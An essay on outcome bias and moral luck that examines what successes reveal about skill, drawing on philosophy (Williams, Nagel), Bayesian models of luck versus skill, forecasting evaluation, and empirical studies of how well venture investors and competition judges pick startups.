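The main objection to calling this a bias is that results can reveal things an evaluator cannot otherwise see. A patient's death may be a sign that the physician missed something in the chart, and a startup's success may be a sign that its backer noticed something in the founders that others overlooked. Baron and Hershey accept this point and distinguish information that only the decider had from information the evaluator shares. The more the decider knew that the evaluator does not, the more reasonable it is to judge by results. An evaluator who knows only that a space shuttle exploded can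 reasonably suspect that someone decided badly. Results are especially useful when deciders have a motive to misrepresent what they knew.

A result can also improve later decisions of the same kind, unless the odds are already known. A flood in the first winter, for example, gave the drawbridge planners a reason to hire an operator for the second winter.

Baron and Hershey designed their experiments to exclude both uses of results. They gave participants the probabilities and said that the decider had no other relevant information. In the fourth experiment, the physician did not perform the operation, so a death could not reflect clumsy surgery. Baron and Hershey acknowledge that participants might not have believed these instructions. Such suspicion is plausible for physicians, who usually know more than a short description contains. It is much less plausible for a roulette wheel, yet the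 experiment with gambles produced the largest gap of the three in which participants rated decisions from −30 to 30.

The experiments show that people overuse results when they have all the relevant information, but not that people are wrong to use results in other situations. Hershey and Baron (1992) returned to the question of when judging by results is justified in *Judgment by outcomes*. Lipshitz (1995), in a reply also titled *Judgment by Outcomes*, describes them as criticizing other research for failing to establish that the practice is a bias. He objects that their criticism rests on a probabilistic version of *affirming the consequent*, the fallacy of reasoning that if A leads to B, and B happened, then A must have happened. He also argues that researchers can study how people judge by outcomes without first settling whether it is a bias.

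Lipshitz is right that a bad result does not prove a bad decision, but it is evidence of one if bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do. The more luck is involved, the weaker that evidence is. In startup investing, where most good bets fail too, a single failure is very weak evidence against the person who made the bet.

There may also be reasons to punish or reward people for results that are unrelated to the quality of their decisions. Baron and Hershey note that it is usually hard to learn what someone knew, and that punishing worse harm more severely may set clearer precedents. A company might base bonuses on results for similar reasons, even though some of the money will go to people who were merely lucky.

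### Williams's Gauguin

The argument so far has assumed that a decision is good or bad when someone makes it, and that results can at most provide evidence about which it was. The philosopher Bernard Williams challenged this assumption in *Moral Luck* (1976). His main example is a somewhat fictionalized version of the painter Paul Gauguin (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "Moral Luck"). Williams describes an artist who turns away from "definite and pressing human claims on him" for the sake of his art (reproduced on the website Information Philosopher).

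1. Gauguin leaves his family to live as a painter. He knows that they have a real claim on him, and he cares about it.
2. He cannot know in advance whether he will become a great painter.
3. If anything justifies his choice, it will be his success.
4. If he fails because he never had it in him to be a great painter, his choice was unjustified.
5. Whether he succeeds depends partly on luck.
6. Therefore, whether his choice was justified depends partly on luck, and he could not have known the answer when he made it.

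The second premise is hard to deny. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* explains that Gauguin might have had good reason to think he was talented, but could not be sure what would come of his talent or whether leaving his family would help or hinder it.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise, which Williams puts as "the only thing that will justify his choice will be success itself". He rejects as absurd the alternative of a rule that Gauguin could have applied beforehand, such as that people may leave their families if they are reasonably convinced that they are great artists. He asks whether Gauguin should have consulted professors of art. That is a fair question for anyone who proposes to test original work by asking established experts, who may reject it because it is original.

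Under the fourth premise, only a failure that comes from Gauguin himself, such as a lack of talent, counts against his choice. Suppose he had injured himself on the way to Tahiti and never painted again. His family would have suffered for nothing, but Williams does not think this would have shown that Gauguin was wrong to go, because nobody would have learned whether he could have succeeded. Similarly, if a startup collapses because a war closes its market, the collapse does not show that its founder's idea was bad.

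The kind of justification matters too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the question as whether Gauguin's choice was rational given his interests, which is separate from whether he treated his family properly. Williams allows that his family might still have a legitimate complaint against him even if he succeeded as a painter.

### Nagel on luck in results

*Moral Luck* (Nagel, 1979) began as a reply to Williams and extends the problem to ordinary cases of blame. Kant held that a good will keeps its full worth even if it achieves nothing, so luck should make no difference to how we judge a person. Nagel finds it plausible that we should not judge people for what they cannot control, but Kant's conclusion still seems wrong to him because much ordinary blame depends on luck. A truck driver who has neglected to have the brakes checked deserves slight criticism if no emergency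 arises, but is to blame for a death if a child runs into the road and the truck can't stop in time. The driver is equally careless in both cases, and only chance determines whether a child runs into the road.

Nagel suggests that blame in cases like this seems to correspond to the degree of fault multiplied by the seriousness of the result. Decisions under uncertainty are harder to explain, because the result can determine whether we praise or condemn them. In 1825 the Decembrists, a group of Russian rebels, persuaded troops to revolt against Tsar Nicholas I. They would be heroes if they had succeeded, but because they failed, Nagel holds them partly responsible for the terrible punishments that the troops suffered. He accepts that we can also assess such a decision by what people could have known at the time, but he thinks the result still matters because, for the person who made the decision,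 "how things turn out determines what he has done".

Nagel's cases do not depend on hindsight bias. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath knows, while rushing upstairs, that they have done something terrible if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if it has not. The parent can make both judgments before learning the outcome, without misremembering anything or misjudging the odds, so correcting people's estimates of probability would not remove the problem.

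Nagel applies the same thought to knowledge, remarking in a footnote that the Nobel Prize does not go to people who turn out to be wrong, "no matter how brilliant their reasoning". This makes sense for a prize meant to honor discoveries. But anyone who uses the list of winners to identify the best reasoners will miss everyone who reasoned as well and was wrong.

### Replies to the problem of luck

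One reply to Williams is that success only reveals what was already true. If Gauguin had the talent when he left, he was right to leave, and his paintings later showed this to everyone else. This explains why failing because of an injury on the way to Tahiti seems different from failing for lack of talent, since only the second failure would reveal anything about his abilities.

But a fact that nobody could know does not make a decision better. If a coin lies hidden under a cup, a bet on heads is no wiser because the coin is heads up. There may also have been no hidden fact about Gauguin to discover. If living in Tahiti made him the painter he became, his success did not reveal a greatness he had before he left. The reply also does not help with Nagel's truck driver. We can know everything about the neglected brakes before the child appears, and we learn nothing new about the driver when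 the child appears.

A second reply is that regret differs from blame. Williams coined the term *agent-regret* for what a driver feels after killing a child through no fault of their own. *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (Sussman, 2014) describes it as distress at the bad consequences of acts for which we are causally but not morally responsible. A failed Gauguin might feel it very strongly without having chosen badly. Nagel similarly objects that if success would not let Gauguin justify himself to other people, the fact that it determines his deepest feelings about his choice shows only that those feelings need not be moral.

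This weakens any attempt to infer from how Gauguin would feel whether he was justified, but it does not explain why other people's verdicts also change. People blame a negligent driver more if the driver kills a child, and the law punishes murder more severely than attempted murder, even when the intended victim survived only because of a bulletproof vest. Baron and Hershey's students were rating strangers, so they had nothing to regret. The reply also leaves agent-regret unexplained. Most people would be disturbed by a faultless driver who felt no worse than a bystander, but if the driver did nothing wrong, it is not obvious what the extra distress is a response to.

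The third reply rejects Williams's central premise. The decision analyst Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, wrote that the evaluation of a decision "must depend on the stakes and the odds, not on the outcome". On this view, Gauguin was justified on the day he left if he had a good enough chance of producing great enough paintings, and later success could not justify him if he had almost no chance. Williams is right that Gauguin could not know he would succeed, but people rarely know that about any important choice, and they can still choose well or badly.

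The odds of success are hard to estimate for a choice like Gauguin's. The heart patient's physician could base the 8 percent figure on many earlier operations, but there is no comparable group of men who left their families to become great painters. Any estimate is therefore rough, but it can still be useful. An artist can learn something by painting part-time for several years and seeing what other painters think, and even a poor estimate can distinguish one chance in ten from one in a million. Williams's joke about the professors of art shows that no one could have certified Gauguin as a genius, but not that all the evidence available to him was worthless.

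The stakes raise a different problem, because the heart patient would both run the risk and enjoy the benefit, while much of the harm from Gauguin's gamble fell on his family. The odds alone can't settle how much of other people's welfare someone may risk for a painting. Rosell's *Decisió, justificació i retrospectivitat* therefore separates the relation between rational and moral justification from the vulnerability of morality to luck. Rosell largely agrees with Williams and holds that what happens after a choice is relevant to its moral assessment.

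Nagel has a more general objection to assessing only the decision. He admits that it seems rational to ignore what happened afterward, but points out that luck also affects a person's temperament, abilities and circumstances. If we discount everything outside a person's control, he argues, eventually nothing remains to praise or blame. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know what people deserve. It matters much less to a funder, who wants to know whether someone's way of making decisions is likely to work again, because good judgment is useful even if the person who has it was lucky to be born with it.

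The third reply therefore gives the best account of decision quality, and it implies that success cannot turn a bad decision into a good one. But it does not cover everything people mean by justification. The result still determines how much harm occurred and what benefits there are to weigh against it, and a person can have duties to those who were harmed even if the decision was not a bad one. A founder who takes a sound risk with relatives' savings and loses the money has made no mistake, but may still owe them an apology and some effort to pay them back.

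## What a success shows about the person who had it

A success can be evidence about the person who had it, though it cannot improve the decision they made. Funders rely on such evidence because a founder's record is often easier to assess than a strange new idea. How much they can learn from a success depends on how much more often skilled people succeed than unskilled people. Unskilled people achieve some kinds of success more often than skilled people do.

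### The ratio of success rates

Denrell, Liu and Maslach (2022), in *Underdogs and One-hit Wonders*, start from a simple case in which 50 percent of skilled people succeed at a task, compared with 5 percent of unskilled people. Out of 100 people of each kind, 50 skilled and 5 unskilled people succeed, so someone who has succeeded has a 50/55, or 91 percent, chance of being skilled. This probability depends on the ratio of the two success rates (the likelihood ratio), which is 10 here, and not on the difference between them. If the rates were 95 percent and 50 percent, the difference would still be 45 percentage points, but someone who succeeded would be only 66 percent likely to be skilled.

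The 91 percent figure also assumes that the two groups are equally large. If one person in ten is skilled, a successful person has a 53 percent chance of being skilled. If one in a hundred is skilled, a population of 10,000 contains 100 skilled people, 50 of whom succeed, and 9,900 unskilled people, 495 of whom succeed. Only 9 percent of the successful people are skilled, even though a skilled person is ten times as likely to succeed.

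By the same rule, a failed startup is only weak evidence that its founder lacks skill. Suppose that 2 percent of skilled founders build a giant company and 0.2 percent of other founders do. Success is still 10 times as likely for a skilled founder. But 98 percent of skilled founders fail, as do 99.8 percent of the others, so a failure lowers the probability that a founder is skilled only from 50 percent to about 49.5 percent.

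An observer also needs to know how many times someone tried. An unskilled person with a 5 percent chance of success per attempt has a 64 percent chance of succeeding at least once in twenty. Paul Graham's early support for Airbnb would therefore be stronger evidence of his judgment if Y Combinator had backed five companies by 2012 instead of roughly 500.

### When one success helps to cause the next

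Two successes are much better evidence of skill than one if they are independent. Their likelihood ratios then multiply, so two successes with a ratio of 10 each have a combined ratio of 100. That would raise the probability of skill from 1 percent to about 50 percent. But successes are often not independent, because a founder whose first company did well finds it easier to raise money and hire good people for the second.

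Denrell and colleagues model this with two rounds. In the first, 60 percent of skilled people and 40 percent of unskilled people succeed. Success brings resources that help in the second round, where 70 percent of the skilled and 59.5 percent of the unskilled who succeeded at first succeed again. Failure uses up resources. Among those who failed at first, 50 percent of the skilled but only 5 percent of the unskilled succeed in the second round. With 1,000 people of each kind, the results are as follows:

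| First round, second round | Skilled people | Unskilled people | Probability of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, success | 420 | 238 | 0.638 |
| Failure, success | 200 | 30 | 0.87 |
| Success, failure | 180 | 162 | 0.526 |
| Failure, failure | 200 | 570 | 0.26 |

People who succeed after a failure are more likely to be skilled than people who succeed twice. After a first success, almost anyone can succeed again, so a second success raises the probability that someone is skilled only from 0.6 to 0.638. After a failure, skilled people are ten times as likely to succeed as unskilled people.

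This result depends heavily on how rarely unskilled people recover from failure. If 20 percent of them recover instead of 5 percent, the probability of skill after a recovery falls to 0.625, slightly below the figure for two successes. At 30 percent, it falls to 0.526, and the order of one success and one failure no longer matters. Recoveries are also uncommon. In the table, a funder who backed only people who had recovered would find 200 of the 1,000 skilled people, compared with 420 for a funder who backed only people with two successes.

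The model also assumes that resources give unskilled people a proportionally larger boost. This seems true of some help for startups, since Denrell and colleagues cite research in which advice helped less capable founders more. But a bad film is unlikely to become a blockbuster even with a huge budget, while a good one needs a large budget to have much chance. In such fields, resources help skilled people more, and a success followed by a failure can suggest less skill than two failures. In one of their examples, the probability of skill is 0.231 after a success and then a failure, but 0.374 after two failures. A funder who doesn't know which kind of field a new venture belongs to has little basis for preferring either pattern, and Denrell and colleagues accept that simply counting successes may then be the better policy.

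### Hockey players and songs

To test the model, researchers need a measure of skill separate from the successes they are trying to interpret. Denrell and colleagues used Canadian players in the National Hockey League. Youth hockey in Canada groups children by calendar year, so a child born in January plays against children up to a year younger. The older children are bigger, and coaches tend to favor them. Almost 40 percent of Canadian professionals were born between January and March, and only about 10 percent between October and December.

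Of the Canadian players who reached the NHL, 92.5 percent had played in Canada's junior league, which counted as an early success. The other 7.5 percent earned 11 percent more on average and scored about 0.22 standard deviations more points. NHL players born late in the year also tended to earn and score more than those born early in the year.

These results fit the model, but they have other possible explanations. Early setbacks may have made some players work harder. Others may have chosen another route to the NHL, such as American college hockey, so missing the junior league was not always a failure. Players who had late birthdays and had also missed the junior league showed the largest advantage. They are probably less than 1 percent of Canadian NHL players, so a few stars could account for much of that advantage.

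The Music Lab experiment is a cleaner test because early success or failure doesn't change a song, whereas it can discourage a person or make them work harder. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) built a website where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers randomly divided the others among eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started at zero.

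Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its share of downloads in the first group, whose members chose without knowing what others had chosen. The same songs fared differently across the eight worlds, even though the audiences were similar. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the researchers report that "almost any other result is possible". When the website listed songs in order of popularity in a second version of the experiment, the gap between hits and flops widened and hits became harder to predict.

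Denrell and colleagues reanalyzed the worlds with ranked lists, measuring a song's early success by its share of downloads among the first 30 visitors. Songs that were popular early tended to be better, as did songs that were popular at the end. But among songs with the same final share, those with a better start tended to be worse. A song with no early downloads and a final share of 1.2 percent had about the same predicted quality as one that started at 6.7 percent and finished at 2.4 percent.

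Knowing a song's early share helped only a little in judging its quality. Final share alone explained 31 percent of the variation in quality, and adding early share raised this to 32 percent. The highest-quality songs tended to finish with the highest shares, so an evaluator looking for the best song would usually do well to pick the most popular one.

Something can become popular because people believe it already is. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity rankings on their website and observed what 12,207 new visitors did. Most songs that falsely appeared popular became popular. According to Denrell and colleagues, only the best songs eventually recovered after appearing at the bottom of the list, so such a recovery was strong evidence of quality.

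Extreme success can be particularly misleading when early success makes later success more likely. Denrell and Liu argue that top performers are often the luckiest rather than the most skilled. A huge result suggests that early luck had an unusually large effect, so someone with a moderately good result may be more skilled. This applies only if the effect of early luck varies between people and observers don't know how large it was for each person.

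### Correct forecasts of extreme events

In the examples so far, skilled people succeed more often than unskilled people under the same conditions. In *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, Denrell and Fang (2010) show that this can be false for predictions of big hits, where a correct prediction can be evidence of poor judgment.

Suppose two people forecast the value of new projects. Values follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. For each project, both forecasters see the same signal, which is the true value plus random noise, also with a variance of 1. Because the true values and the noise vary equally, on average half of any signal is noise. One forecaster is calibrated and therefore predicts half the signal, while the other, the overreactor, predicts the full signal.

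| | Calibrated forecaster | Overreactor |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast after a signal of 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Mean squared error over all projects | 0.5 | 1 |
| Mean squared error when the true value is 3 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Share of forecasts above 2.5 | 0.02% | 3.9% |

The mean squared error is the average squared gap between forecasts and true values. Over all projects, the overreactor's is twice as large as the calibrated forecaster's. But the ranking reverses for projects with a true value of 3, which are very rare. Their signals average 3, so the calibrated forecaster's forecasts average 1.5. That gap of 1.5 adds 2.25 to the calibrated forecaster's error, and the remaining half of the noise adds 0.25, for a total of 2.5. The overreactor's forecasts are right on average, so their error comes only from the noise, which has a variance of 1. Anyone who judges the two forecasters only by these big successes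 will therefore prefer the one who is less accurate overall.

The calibrated forecaster has not made a mistake about these projects. A signal of 3 usually comes from a less valuable project with lucky noise, and nobody can tell beforehand which are the exceptions. The calibrated forecaster does better whenever the true value is between about −1.7 and 1.7, as it is for 92 percent of projects.

A forecast above 2.5 is a bold call, and it is correct if the true value is also above 2.5. The overreactor makes about 30 times as many correct bold calls as the calibrated forecaster. If the two types are equally common, someone who has just made a correct bold call has about a 97 percent chance of being an overreactor. Yet only about one in ten of the overreactor's bold calls is correct.

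The overreactor can still help an investor choose among projects. Halving every number leaves the order unchanged, so an investor choosing the ten best projects from a list would get the same ten from either forecaster. But the overreactor is worse at judging what a project is worth. If a project costs 1 and the signal is 1.5, the overreactor will invest, although such projects are worth only 0.75 on average.

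### Experiments and economists' forecasts

Denrell and Fang found data consistent with their model in two laboratory experiments. The introduction to a 2013 interview with Denrell, *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, says that people whose wild predictions came true were on average the worst forecasters. Denrell says that wild predictions in the laboratory seemed to reflect personality. Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that forecasters who "overreact to signals" are more likely to predict extreme events.

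They also studied roughly 50 professional economists whose forecasts appeared in a Wall Street Journal survey between July 2002 and July 2005, according to FT Alphaville's *Why Do We Keep Paying for Econ. Forecasts?* (2011). An outcome counted as extreme if it was 20 percent higher or lower than the economists' average prediction. Economists who had predicted more of these outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. The economist who correctly predicted the largest number of them, six, missed the actual figures by 41.5 percent on average, compared with 17.4 percent for the others.

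In the last period of the data, Sung Won Sohn's forecast came closest to the outcome. He was one of the few to predict high inflation, and he credited a visit to a California clothing producer that could not make its $250 jeans fast enough to meet demand. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55. Someone who knew only about his inflation forecast would have had a much better impression of his record.

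The sample is small, and three years contain few independent surprises. If inflation is unexpectedly high several times in a row, an economist who always predicts high inflation will get several hits from one opinion. The threshold for "extreme" was also low at times. Short-term American interest rates were around 1 percent for part of this period, so a rate only 0.2 percentage points from the average forecast could count as extreme.

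The economists may also have had reasons to exaggerate. Denrell says that he and Fang chose this survey because its forecasters had no incentive to be optimistic. But Mitchell and Pearce, who studied the same newspaper's panel in *Professional Forecasts of Interest Rates and Exchange Rates* (2004), cite research suggesting that professional forecasters may gain from making more extreme forecasts than they would if only accuracy mattered. An economist who wants attention could understand the evidence well and still publish an extreme forecast. The reason for the exaggeration hardly matters to someone who needs a forecast, but it matters more to an employer who wants to know how well the economist can think.

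The survey therefore shows that counting people's successful bold predictions can be a bad way to find accurate forecasters, at least in a field where outcomes are hard to predict. This conclusion is narrower than Denrell's statement that such predictions "don't signal the competence of the predictor at all".

### The forecaster's dilemma

After the financial crisis of 2008, journalists celebrated economists who had predicted it and asked why the others had not. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows that judging forecasters only after extreme events rewards exaggeration. In one of its simulations, a "perfect" forecaster uses all the available information correctly, while an "extremist" adds 2.5 to every one of the perfect forecaster's predictions. Over 10,000 cases, the mean squared error is 0.67 for the perfect forecaster and 6.96 for the extremist. But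 if an evaluator looks only at the largest 5 percent of outcomes, the extremist has the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12.

The problem also affects forecasts that give probabilities. Statisticians call a scoring rule *proper* if forecasters can expect their best score by reporting what they believe. Lerch and colleagues explain that a proper rule stops being proper if the evaluator gives some outcomes more weight than others. The forecaster's best strategy is then to multiply the probability of each outcome by its weight and rescale the results so they add up to 100 percent.

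Suppose an economist thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a financial crisis next year, and the public gives nine times as much attention to forecasts in years with a crisis. The weighted chances are 9 × 10 = 90 for a crisis and 1 × 90 = 90 for no crisis, so the economist should announce a 50 percent chance. If the public checks forecasts only after a crisis, the best strategy is to predict one every year.

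Forecasters can also suffer for being honest. An earthquake killed 309 people in the Italian city of L'Aquila in 2009, and in 2012 a court convicted six scientists and an official of involuntary manslaughter over the lack of a warning. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015. If seismologists face prosecution for missed earthquakes but not for false alarms, they have a strong reason to issue warnings they don't believe.

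One solution is to score the probability that forecasters give to extreme outcomes in every period, including those when nothing extreme happens. An economist who predicts a crisis every year then loses points in each quiet year. Lerch and colleagues found that under such rules the perfect forecaster again ranked above the extremist. They also found that an ordinary proper score over all outcomes was often at least as good at identifying the better forecast, even when the evaluator cared mainly about extremes.

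Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, proposes the simpler check of grouping cases by what the forecaster predicted instead of by what happened. His example is a supermarket that forecasts average daily sales for each of 10,000 products. If a manager looks only at products that sold nothing on a given day, every forecast will look too high, because no forecast of average sales can be below zero. The manager should instead take all products with forecasts of about five sales and check whether they sold five on average.

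The overreactor in the earlier example fails this check. Projects that the overreactor values at 3 turn out to be worth 1.5 on average, while those the calibrated forecaster values at 3 are worth 3 on average. A funder could check a reviewer's probabilities in the same way.

However, the funder would also need results for at least some of the rejected proposals. The check also requires many forecasts, especially when the chances of success are small. And a reviewer who can't tell good proposals from bad ones can still pass it by giving every proposal the base rate, since those forecasts will be well calibrated.

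### When hits do show skill

The overreactor looked good in the earlier example partly because both forecasters had equally good information. Suppose there is also an expert who sees each project's true value. The expert correctly identifies 0.62 percent of all projects as worth more than 2.5, and the overreactor correctly identifies 0.39 percent. A single hit is therefore slight evidence of expertise, because an expert is about 1.6 times as likely as an overreactor to have one. If experts are much rarer than overreactors, the person with the hit is still probably an overreactor.

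An observer can tell the expert from the overreactor by looking at all their bold calls. The expert's are always right, while the overreactor's are right one time in ten. If someone has made three bold calls and all three were right, the likelihood ratio in favor of the expert is 1,000. But the overreactor would average six correct calls out of sixty, so repeated hits are strong evidence only if the observer also knows about the misses. The economist with six correct extreme forecasts made many large errors in other forecasts.

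A perfect streak is less impressive if many people were trying for one. Gardner's *What we can learn from Paul the Octopus* discusses the octopus that became famous for picking the winners of eight World Cup soccer matches. The odds of calling eight coin tosses in a row are 1 in 256, so if a million people guess at random, about 3,900 will have perfect records. Observers can be impressed by the octopus's record if they chose it before the first match, but if they heard about it only after the eighth, they should ask how many other predictors had failed.

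Henderson, Raynor and Ahmed (2012), in *How long must a firm be great to rule out chance?*, applied the same reasoning to American companies between 1965 and 2008. Deloitte's *You should be so lucky* reports that fewer than 350 of more than 25,000 companies had records the researchers could distinguish from randomness. A company needed at least ten years in the top 10 percent to stand out, because one good year often leads to another even without exceptional skill, and companies can therefore have long runs of luck. If each year were an independent draw, a much shorter streak would be enough.

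Forecasting tournaments avoid the problem of missing failures by recording every forecast. *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) describes a competition run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, in which participants gave probabilities for world events. They lost points both for giving high probabilities to events that did not happen and for giving low probabilities to events that did. Under these rules, one wild prediction that came true could not make up for many that failed.

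The chance that a success reflects skill also depends on how widely skill varies. Denrell contrasts startups with the Olympic 100 meters, where nobody can qualify without exceptional ability and luck has little effect on who wins. If a few founders are hundreds of times better than the rest, building one giant company is strong evidence that a founder is one of them.

Large differences in results do not prove equally large differences in skill. *How much does performance differ between people?* finds that the top 1 percent account for between 4 percent and more than 80 percent of total performance, depending on the field, and that startup valuations and scientific citations are among the more unequal measures. But these figures include luck, and in the Music Lab experiment, the gap between hits and flops grew when visitors could see what others had downloaded, although the songs were the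 same. Separating skill from luck would ideally involve watching the same people try many times with similar resources. Economists make dozens of forecasts, but few founders start even five companies, and those who succeed with their first rarely start their second with the same resources as everyone else.

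## How well investors and judges pick new companies

Unlike a founder, an investor may judge thousands of companies, so researchers have compared investors' and judges' opinions of new companies with how those companies later did. They find that investors and judges have modest skill at choosing from a large pool, and much less at ranking the companies that pass the first screening.

### The odds of a very large success

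*VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often young American startups become very large successes. It counts a company as successful if it went public or sold at a valuation above $500 million, or if it raised more than $500 million. Among startups raising their first money, 1.9 percent succeed, compared with 3.2 percent of startups backed by Y Combinator and 5.6 percent of startups backed by leading venture firms.

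A probability of 1.9 percent is odds of 1.9 to 98.1, and 5.6 percent is odds of 5.6 to 94.4, about three times as high, so backing from a leading firm has a likelihood ratio of about 3. Raising the probability of a very large success from 1.9 percent to 50 percent would take a likelihood ratio of 98.1/1.9, or about 52. Three independent signs as strong as a leading firm's backing would have a combined ratio of only 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Because returns are skewed, leading firms can still be excellent investors even though about 94 of every 100 companies they back don't become very large successes.

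### Choosing from thousands of companies

*Venture Capital Start-up Selection* (Jang and Kaplan, 2025) studies the records of a Chicago venture firm that invests in very young companies in the American Midwest. The records include the companies the firm turned down and what it thought of them at the time. Between August 2015 and December 2021, the firm considered 8,815 deals. It analyzed 366 in depth, scoring each company on its team, market, product and prospects for further funding or a sale, and it invested in 114.

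Jang and Kaplan then looked up how the companies had done by March 2024. They counted a company as failed if it had closed, did not appear in a commercial database of startups, or had raised no money since 2020, unless another company had bought it. The results below exclude companies that the firm rejected for being in the wrong region.

| | Not scored | Scored but rejected | Funded |
|---|---|---|---|
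| Number of companies | 5,041 | 244 | 114 |
| Raised over $1 million | 24% | 61% | 88% |
| Raised over $10 million | 7% | 15% | 32% |
| Raised over $25 million | 3% | 5% | 13% |
| Raised over $50 million | 1% | 2% | 4% |
| Failed | 56% | 32% | 26% |

The firm evidently picked companies better than chance. If success means raising over $10 million, 32 percent of the companies it funded succeeded (its precision), against a base rate of about 8 percent, so its decision to invest had a likelihood ratio between 5 and 6. It funded only about 9 percent of all the successful companies (its recall), but it could not have funded most of them, since its three funds in this period held only about $41 million. Only five of the funded companies raised over $50 million, which is too few to show whether the firm could pick the biggest winners.

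Raising money is an imperfect measure of success. By the end of 2022, half of the firm's investments that had raised at least $10 million were worth more than three times their cost, compared with about a tenth of those that had raised less. But one company that raised less than $1 million sold for almost 70 times what the firm had paid.

### Teams and products

The team and product scores differed most between the companies the firm funded and those it scored but rejected. Jang and Kaplan divided each score into five equal groups. A company one group higher on team was about 4 percentage points more likely to get over $1 million. A company one group higher on product was about 3.5 points more likely to get over $10 million, while the team score had no significant effect at that level once the other scores were taken into account. Jang and Kaplan infer that the firm gave too much weight to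 teams. Fred Wilson drew nearly the opposite lesson from Airbnb, that investors should back great entrepreneurs regardless of their idea.

One explanation is that a startup's early progress depends on particular people developing a product, but outside investors will fund rapid growth only if the business could run without those people. Another possibility is that the team score predicted which startups other investors would like. A startup raises its first $1 million by persuading early investors, and Jang and Kaplan cite an experiment in which such investors responded more strongly to information about the team than to evidence of the company's progress.

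Taken alone, the team score correlated with raising over $10 million almost as strongly as the product score did (0.148 versus 0.152), which weakens the case against team scores. But correlations of that size account for only about 2 percent of the variation in results, so neither score was much use by itself.

Companies with high scores for both product and market were about 28 percentage points more likely than others to raise over $10 million. Jang and Kaplan calculate that choosing companies this way would have worked slightly better than the firm's own decisions. However, they tried several combinations of scores and tested them on the same companies they used to find the pattern, so the rule would probably do worse on new companies.

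### Why some studies find no skill

*Entrepreneurship as Experimentation* (Kerr, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2014) examined a larger venture firm that had an excellent record and had invested more than $1 billion over a decade. Its partners scored each company when they first invested. The correlation between their average scores and the eventual returns was only 0.1, and the companies that did extremely well had received much the same scores as those that failed. About 60 percent of the investments lost money. Kerr and colleagues conclude that investors can't know in advance which ideas will work, so they need to test them with small sums first.

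However, these scores cover only companies that the firm decided to fund. This creates *range restriction*, which can make a useful predictor look useless because everyone in the sample already rates highly on it. For instance, height helps people become professional basketball players, but it is a poor guide to which professionals are best.

The effect can be large. Suppose that scores and results both follow bell curves, with a correlation *r* of 0.3 among all applicants, and that a firm funds the 1 percent with the highest scores. The scores of the funded companies then vary only about 0.31 times as much as those of all applicants. If *u* is this ratio, the correlation among funded companies is

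*ru* / √(1 − *r*² + *r*²*u*²),

which is about 0.10, the same as the figure that Kerr and colleagues found. Yet the firm's screening would be valuable. If 1.9 percent of all applicants were future giants, about 9 percent of the funded companies would be. A correlation of 0.1 among funded companies does not prove that a firm has this much skill, but it is what we would expect to see if it did.

Range restriction is a less convincing explanation for the results of a large business plan competition in Nigeria. *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* (McKenzie and Sansone, 2019) studied the competition's first year, which drew 23,844 applications. After a first screening, 4,517 applicants submitted full plans that averaged 13,000 words. Twenty trained judges scored the plans out of 100 without knowing who had written them, usually spending 30 to 45 minutes on each. About 1,200 winners received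 grants averaging almost $50,000.

McKenzie and Sansone compared the judges' scores with results three years later for more than 2,100 applicants. Among those who had not won, the scores had no significant relation to whether the business was operating or to its employment, sales or profits, though higher-scoring plans tended to do slightly worse. Among winners, those with higher scores had somewhat more employees, but the relation was no longer significant after McKenzie and Sansone allowed for the larger grants that high scorers received.

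The judges' scores in this sample ranged from 2 to 91, so they saw large differences between plans. The range was still somewhat restricted, because the sample included few applicants who had missed the semifinals. But the lowest scorers in the sample did no worse than the rest, which suggests that the judges could not reliably recognize even bad plans.

Other methods were only a little better. Among applicants who had not won, predicting the same result for everyone was 58.8 percent accurate on whether they would be running a business. A short test of abstract reasoning raised this to 67.1 percent, and machine learning with 566 pieces of information did no better. McKenzie and Sansone also tried to identify the top tenth of firms by employment or profits. Using the judges' scores, they identified 13 to 16 percent of these firms, compared with 10 percent expected by chance. With most of the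 other methods, they identified about 20 percent, but each test included only about 21 top firms, so these differences may be due to luck.

The judges may have been better at assessing people than plans. They gave a separate mark for each applicant's ability to manage, and this mark predicted all four outcomes among applicants who did not win. It predicted none of them among the winners, perhaps because a large grant kept nearly all of those businesses going.

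These studies also define success differently. The Nigerian survey measured whether ordinary businesses survived and how big they were after three years, while Kerr and colleagues measured returns that depended on a few enormous winners. A judge might be good at spotting businesses that will survive but bad at spotting enormous winners, or the reverse.

### Industries where experts do better

An expert's verdict can affect a company by bringing it money or discouraging its founder, which makes it harder to test whether the verdict was accurate. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky largely avoided this problem in *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation* (2020) by studying a mentoring service at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The mentors were experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives. They read short summaries of new ventures without meeting the founders, then said which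 ventures they wanted to work with. The founders did not learn how many mentors were interested.

An earlier version of the study, *Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (2015), followed 652 ventures that joined the service between 2005 and 2012. About 22 percent of them went on to sell a product or service regularly. Ventures with one standard deviation more interested mentors were 3.8 percentage points more likely to do so. The effect is modest, and regular sales are only a modest success, but range restriction was slight because the service turned away few ventures.

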